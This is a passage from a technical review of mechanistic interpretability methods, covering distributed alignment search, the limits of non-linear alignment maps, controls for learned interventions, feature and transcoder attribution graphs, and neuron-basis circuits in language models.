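IIA shows only part of this because it measures how many answers are correct, not how far each one moved. In 555 of the 1,103 cases, DAS was significantly more accurate than swapping the whole readout, and so more accurate than the network itself on the source inputs. In another 317, both were 100% accurate, so IIA couldn't show the excess.

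### Inside the network

Earlier in the network, the effect G of copying one activation has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared G with the effect of DAS at 18,221 places, each one part of a sentence at one layer, in six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In a film review containing "I cherished it", for example, copying the verb's whole activation at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.09 T, while swapping along the direction DAS learned had one of 0.86 T.

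At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence, had no detectable positive effect. Most of these changes were small (median 0.04 T), but a map of DAS scores would mark these places as part of the mechanism.

Much of the excess over G comes from attention. A learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched token, even when copying the whole activation does not. Holding all later attention patterns at their base-run values removed 58% of the excess, while whole-activation patching kept 90% of its effect.

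The size of the learned effect again depended on the target of the loss. Squared error with target T gave effects above G, by a median of 0.09 T, whereas the same loss with target G gave effects close to G. The second result is partly expected, since the loss is lowest when the effect equals G, and it does not confirm that the new direction carries the variable.

CausalGym ranks methods on 29 tasks, but its released code passes the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of them. On the other ten, DAS scored above whole-activation patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600 comparisons. Correcting the order raised simple methods, such as taking the difference between class averages, to about the level of whole-activation patching on the affected tasks, and DAS remained above it. CausalGym also reports selectivity,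 the score on a task minus the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-activation patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

Some published recoveries above 100% may be noise. Tigges and colleagues reported that a direction for sentiment recovered 109.8% of the effect of changing the input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an interval of 85% to 137%, which includes 100%.

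### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

DAS normally rotates the activation before swapping coordinates, but it could use any invertible map φ: apply φ, swap some coordinates, then apply its inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

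1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The first three make the alignment possible. No layer loses information about the input, and every answer has an activation that produces it. A sufficiently complex map can therefore act as a lookup table that turns each swap into an activation that produces the required answer.

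In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used an invertible neural network as φ. On IOI, this map reached an IIA of essentially 100% in Pythia models with random weights. It also worked well on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The theorem's fifth assumption excludes both cases, so these experiments are separate evidence that the map can supply a computation that the network lacks. But on the task with two pairs of shapes, the map stayed at about 50% for an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was a copy of the first input, probably because the map wasn't complex enough.

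One reply is to test the map on new data. When the training and test prompts contained different names, the IOI map had low IIA. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should matter and describe the construction in their proof as extreme overfitting.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. As Pythia-410M learned IOI, a linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, but it was sometimes higher, so linear maps may also partly learn the task.

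*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case against relying on linearity. They tested a deliberately absurd algorithm in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but one direction in its activations separates masculine from feminine subjects and another changes the verb's number. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could link these directions, so that swapping the subject's gender changed the verb. Both directions can have normal uses elsewhere, unlike the idle neurons that Makelov and colleagues described.

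The same map found a more plausible variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which was whether to carry a 1 when adding two-digit numbers. Rotations alone had failed to find it. But removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random subspaces left it at 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the model doesn't use the subspace, but note that other components could have compensated.

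### Controls for a learned intervention

No single control catches all these problems. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network reveals when the map, rather than the network, performs the computation. Geiger and colleagues ran this test in their original work and found that rotations gained nothing in small random networks but did better as the hidden layer grew much larger than the input. The test can't detect a direction that relies on something a trained network has learned for another purpose.

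| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| New names, facts or templates | A map that memorises its training inputs | An overshoot common to all inputs |
| An untrained network | A map that supplies the computation | A misuse of directions learned in training |
| Removing the part that later layers ignore | Some dormant pathways | Links between two directions that both have uses |
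| Ablating the learned subspace | A subspace the task doesn't need | A subspace the network uses but has a backup for |
| Copying the whole activation | An effect larger than the network's own | A direction with the right effect by the wrong route |

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the last control into a reporting check:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, both alone and as an addition to one other part of the sentence. Use whichever context gives the larger effect on the training pairs, and call its value on the test pairs G*.
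2. Report the learned effect divided by G*. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the loss.
3. If G* isn't clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, so there is little reason to leave it out.

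The check should catch the absurd grammar rule, because copying the activation for "woman" in place of "man" shouldn't make the verb plural. But it compares only the sizes of effects, so it can miss a wrong direction whose effect is the right size. In the small network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so its ratio is 1. Conversely, they found a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that further experiments supported as the model's real signal for name order. Its effect was 1.14 times that of the whole activation, so the check would attribute part of that effect to the loss.

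Redundancy can also make the check give a wrong result. If a network keeps copies of a variable at two positions in the same layer, as the OR network does, G* detects them because it includes a second position. With three copies, G* would be zero even though the network uses all of them.

The check also requires the target to be the source run's own answer. In the carry experiment, the base might be 27 + 64 = 91 and the source 18 + 11 = 29. Changing only the carry should give 81, but copying the whole activation would tend to give 29. For many interesting variables, the target similarly differs from the source run's answer, because the algorithm combines them with others that should stay fixed. Researchers studying these variables have to rely more on ablation and on tests with new inputs.

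## Circuits made of neurons and learned features

DAS looks for one variable that the researcher has already named, whereas a circuit search needs a full set of units in advance. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to one task, so researchers have tried smaller units, either single neurons or features that a second network learns.

### Features as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, chose learned features because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. Their features come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation x as

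x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ, and fᵢ is how active the feature is on the current input. The term b is the same for all inputs. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. The error term ε is whatever the sum doesn't reproduce, so the equation is exact, and Marks and colleagues can treat every fᵢ and every ε as a node without changing what the network computes.

They scored the nodes with the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations, using ten steps. The plain first-order estimate was also accurate, except in the earliest layers.

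On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the feature circuits include error terms, each a whole vector that nobody can interpret, and removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The test also left out the first two layers, where features tend to respond to particular words. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like" → "does"), Marks and colleagues worked out a plausible algorithm from a smaller circuit of 86 nodes, but that circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

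The features were more convincing when people used them to change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read descriptions of the features in the classifier's circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The person could therefore use the descriptions to predict correctly how removing features would affect the classifier on inputs unlike its training data.

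The advantage of learned features over neurons depended on which values were counted as neurons. Marks and colleagues used coordinates of each block's output, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the MLP activations before the block's final matrix. The nonlinearity acts on each of these activations separately, which favors computations that align with them. In Llama-3.1-8B, using these activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. When RelP scores were also used, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which eliminated the advantage of learned features.

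A small circuit can still fail to explain anything. Researchers who replicated the method of Marks and colleagues in GPT-2 small looked at the highest-scoring feature just before the output for each of five prompts. It matched the model's preferred next token for only two prompts, where the tokens were a closing parenthesis and the word "question". The strongest features further back either had no clear meaning or responded to casual exclamations, and two of the three were the same for both prompts. Five prompts are a small sample, and whether a feature has a clear meaning is a subjective judgment. The researchers suspected that the problem came from learning features separately at each point in the network, and that they needed features spanning several layers.

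### Building a substitute network

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use features of that kind in *Circuit Tracing*. At the AI company Anthropic, they trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. A transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLP blocks compute, instead of only describing their activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

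If the transcoder simply takes over from all the MLP blocks, the new network often behaves differently. On test prompts that the 18-layer model answered correctly but without high confidence, the two networks preferred the same next token only about half of the time. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer copy:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, MLP outputs and normalisation denominators (the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream).
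2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features.
3. Fix the attention patterns and denominators at their stored values.
4. Add the transcoder's error on this prompt to each MLP output as a constant.

The copy now has exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this is true only for the given prompt, because the error terms differ for every input.

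Fixing the attention patterns and denominators leaves only linear operations between one feature and the next. If feature s has activation aₛ, and w is the derivative of feature t's input with respect to aₛ, the edge between them is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

The edges into t, including those from tokens and error terms, add up to its input. Unlike an EAP score, each direct contribution is exact, because the derivative is constant. Effects over several steps can still be nonlinear, because a feature becomes active only if its input passes a threshold.

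This procedure produces an attribution graph that is exact for the copy but may not be exact for the original network. Suppose the original computes A = X in its first MLP block and Y = A in its second. A transcoder could learn one feature, F = X, that writes both A and Y. It would reproduce both blocks on every input with no error term. But setting A to 0 would set Y to 0 in the original and leave Y unchanged in the copy, because there F writes Y directly. A perfect match on outputs, and even on every MLP activation, therefore does not support the mechanism claim.

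Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of this. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path through seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these steps into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model does pass the information through those steps, the graph leaves them out.

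### Testing the graphs in the original model

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), treats the graphs as hypotheses and tests them in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph has a path from Dallas features to Texas features to features that promote "Austin", as well as a more direct path. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

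The last result is the most informative, because the original model produces the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this makes the test partly independent of the substitute, since a misleading graph would tend to predict effects that don't occur. Effects on other features can be a weaker test, because the interventions fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers, which guarantees that the direct effects within that range agree with the graph.

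Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring the change in later features. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. In another test, they disturbed the original model and the copy in the same way. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about nearby effects than about long chains of effects.

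The case studies also tested predictions under favorable conditions. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, often set them to negative multiples of their normal values, and used the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. Some predictions still failed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing a feature for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing a feature for the final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

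*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar comparison on an image-generation model. The actual effects of ablation could differ by a factor of ten or more among pairs of features with similar predicted influence. The graph was internally consistent, so checking its arithmetic would not have found this problem.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only successful cases. The known failures include:

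- **Attention.** In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but can't explain why the model attended to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later extended the graphs to include explanations of attention patterns.
- **Error terms.** When a user hid a request for malware behind scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.
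- **Inactive features.** The model may answer a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features. The graph normally contains only active features, so it omits them.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

Using the model's own neurons avoids the need for a substitute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Researchers usually attributed polysemanticity to superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata thinks most apparent cases are instead neurons that gradually extended a single role. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

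From early audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He says the figures depend on how much weak activity the audit includes and on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presented Goodfire's measurements in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its MLP sub-networks, known as experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell random text from passages that activated a neuron, with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was ablated, replacing its strong activations with values simulated from its description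 undid 73% of the reversible damage.

The simulation result is stronger evidence than the 95%, because random text is easy to rule out and the simulation measures the effect on the model. Neither result shows which neurons work together on a task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the circuit for a single fact may be large even if each neuron has a clear role.

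The number of neurons needed may also grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep per token to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number increased about twentyfold.

### How much of a neuron group is necessary

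Goodfire illustrated its case with a riddle whose answer is Scar, who killed the father of Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B made it answer "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how many of the neurons in such a group are needed. He used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, rather than Goodfire's own neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so all of them can be tested.

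To choose a group of neurons for a two-step question, Yavuz ranks neurons by a gradient estimate of their effects and measures the exact effects of the top 300. The group is the six with the largest measured effects plus the next six by estimated effect. He then patches in their activations from a question about the first step alone, such as who the main character is. The answer flips if the model now prefers the intermediate answer (Simba) to the final one (Scar). The table gives effects as fractions of the original logit difference between the two answers (the margin), so an effect above 1 flips the answer.

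| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by the group | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect on the group's own question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
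| Median effect on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The full group was rarely necessary, and often two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This was more likely when the model was less confident. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The pattern is also partly arithmetic. If the neurons' effects simply added up, two disjoint subsets could both flip the answer only if the group's total effect was more than twice the margin, which is easier when the margin is small. (The measured effects were slightly less than additive, so a somewhat smaller total can be enough.)

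Disjoint subsets of this kind may be parts of the same mechanism. For example, either input to an AND gate can change the output on its own. Yavuz's results fit an AND gate, or a sum that has to pass a threshold, at least as well as they fit two separate circuits.

The groups transferred well to new phrasings of the same question, where the ranking of subsets by effect was almost identical (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). They hardly transferred to other questions. Even on its own question, a group may disrupt the correct answer more than it supplies the intermediate answer. Patching in its activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by a median of 85% to 92%.

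A separate experiment with Qwen3-0.6B shows why comparing a group with random neurons isn't enough. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activity barely varied. The model depends on these neurons staying at their usual level, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

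These experiments cover only the last token position and up to 11 questions per model. The selection also favours neurons that matter individually, so it could miss those that matter only in combination.

### Whether finer units reveal the mechanism

Finer units make it easier to test claims about mechanisms directly. Replacing "Texas" with "California" is an interchange intervention on a named intermediate variable, and it changed the answer as expected under the proposed algorithm.

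But the variable "Texas" is a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues assembled by hand, though they did so before measuring the effects of the interventions. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that promotes the word "during" and found none that was active on all twelve prompts they tried. Larger transcoders also tended to produce more specific features, so the apparent steps of an algorithm can depend on the transcoder's size.

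The units can also hide the structure of a computation. In a review of replications by five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors note that other research found models that represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits. Both descriptions could be useful, but the graph for one sum records one calculation and doesn't directly show the general algorithm.

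Smaller units strengthen the claim that a circuit identifies a mechanism only if groups of those units predict the effects of interventions in the original model. Much of the difficulty then lies in choosing and grouping the units. Using neurons avoids the risk of a misleading substitute, but they still need grouping. For the Dallas question, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found 257 high-scoring neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its researchers picked 23 of them by hand. These formed six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues, and steering five of the six changed the model's preferred answer. The researchers knew which groups to expect, but finding the same steps in a different model with different units is better evidence for those steps than either graph alone.
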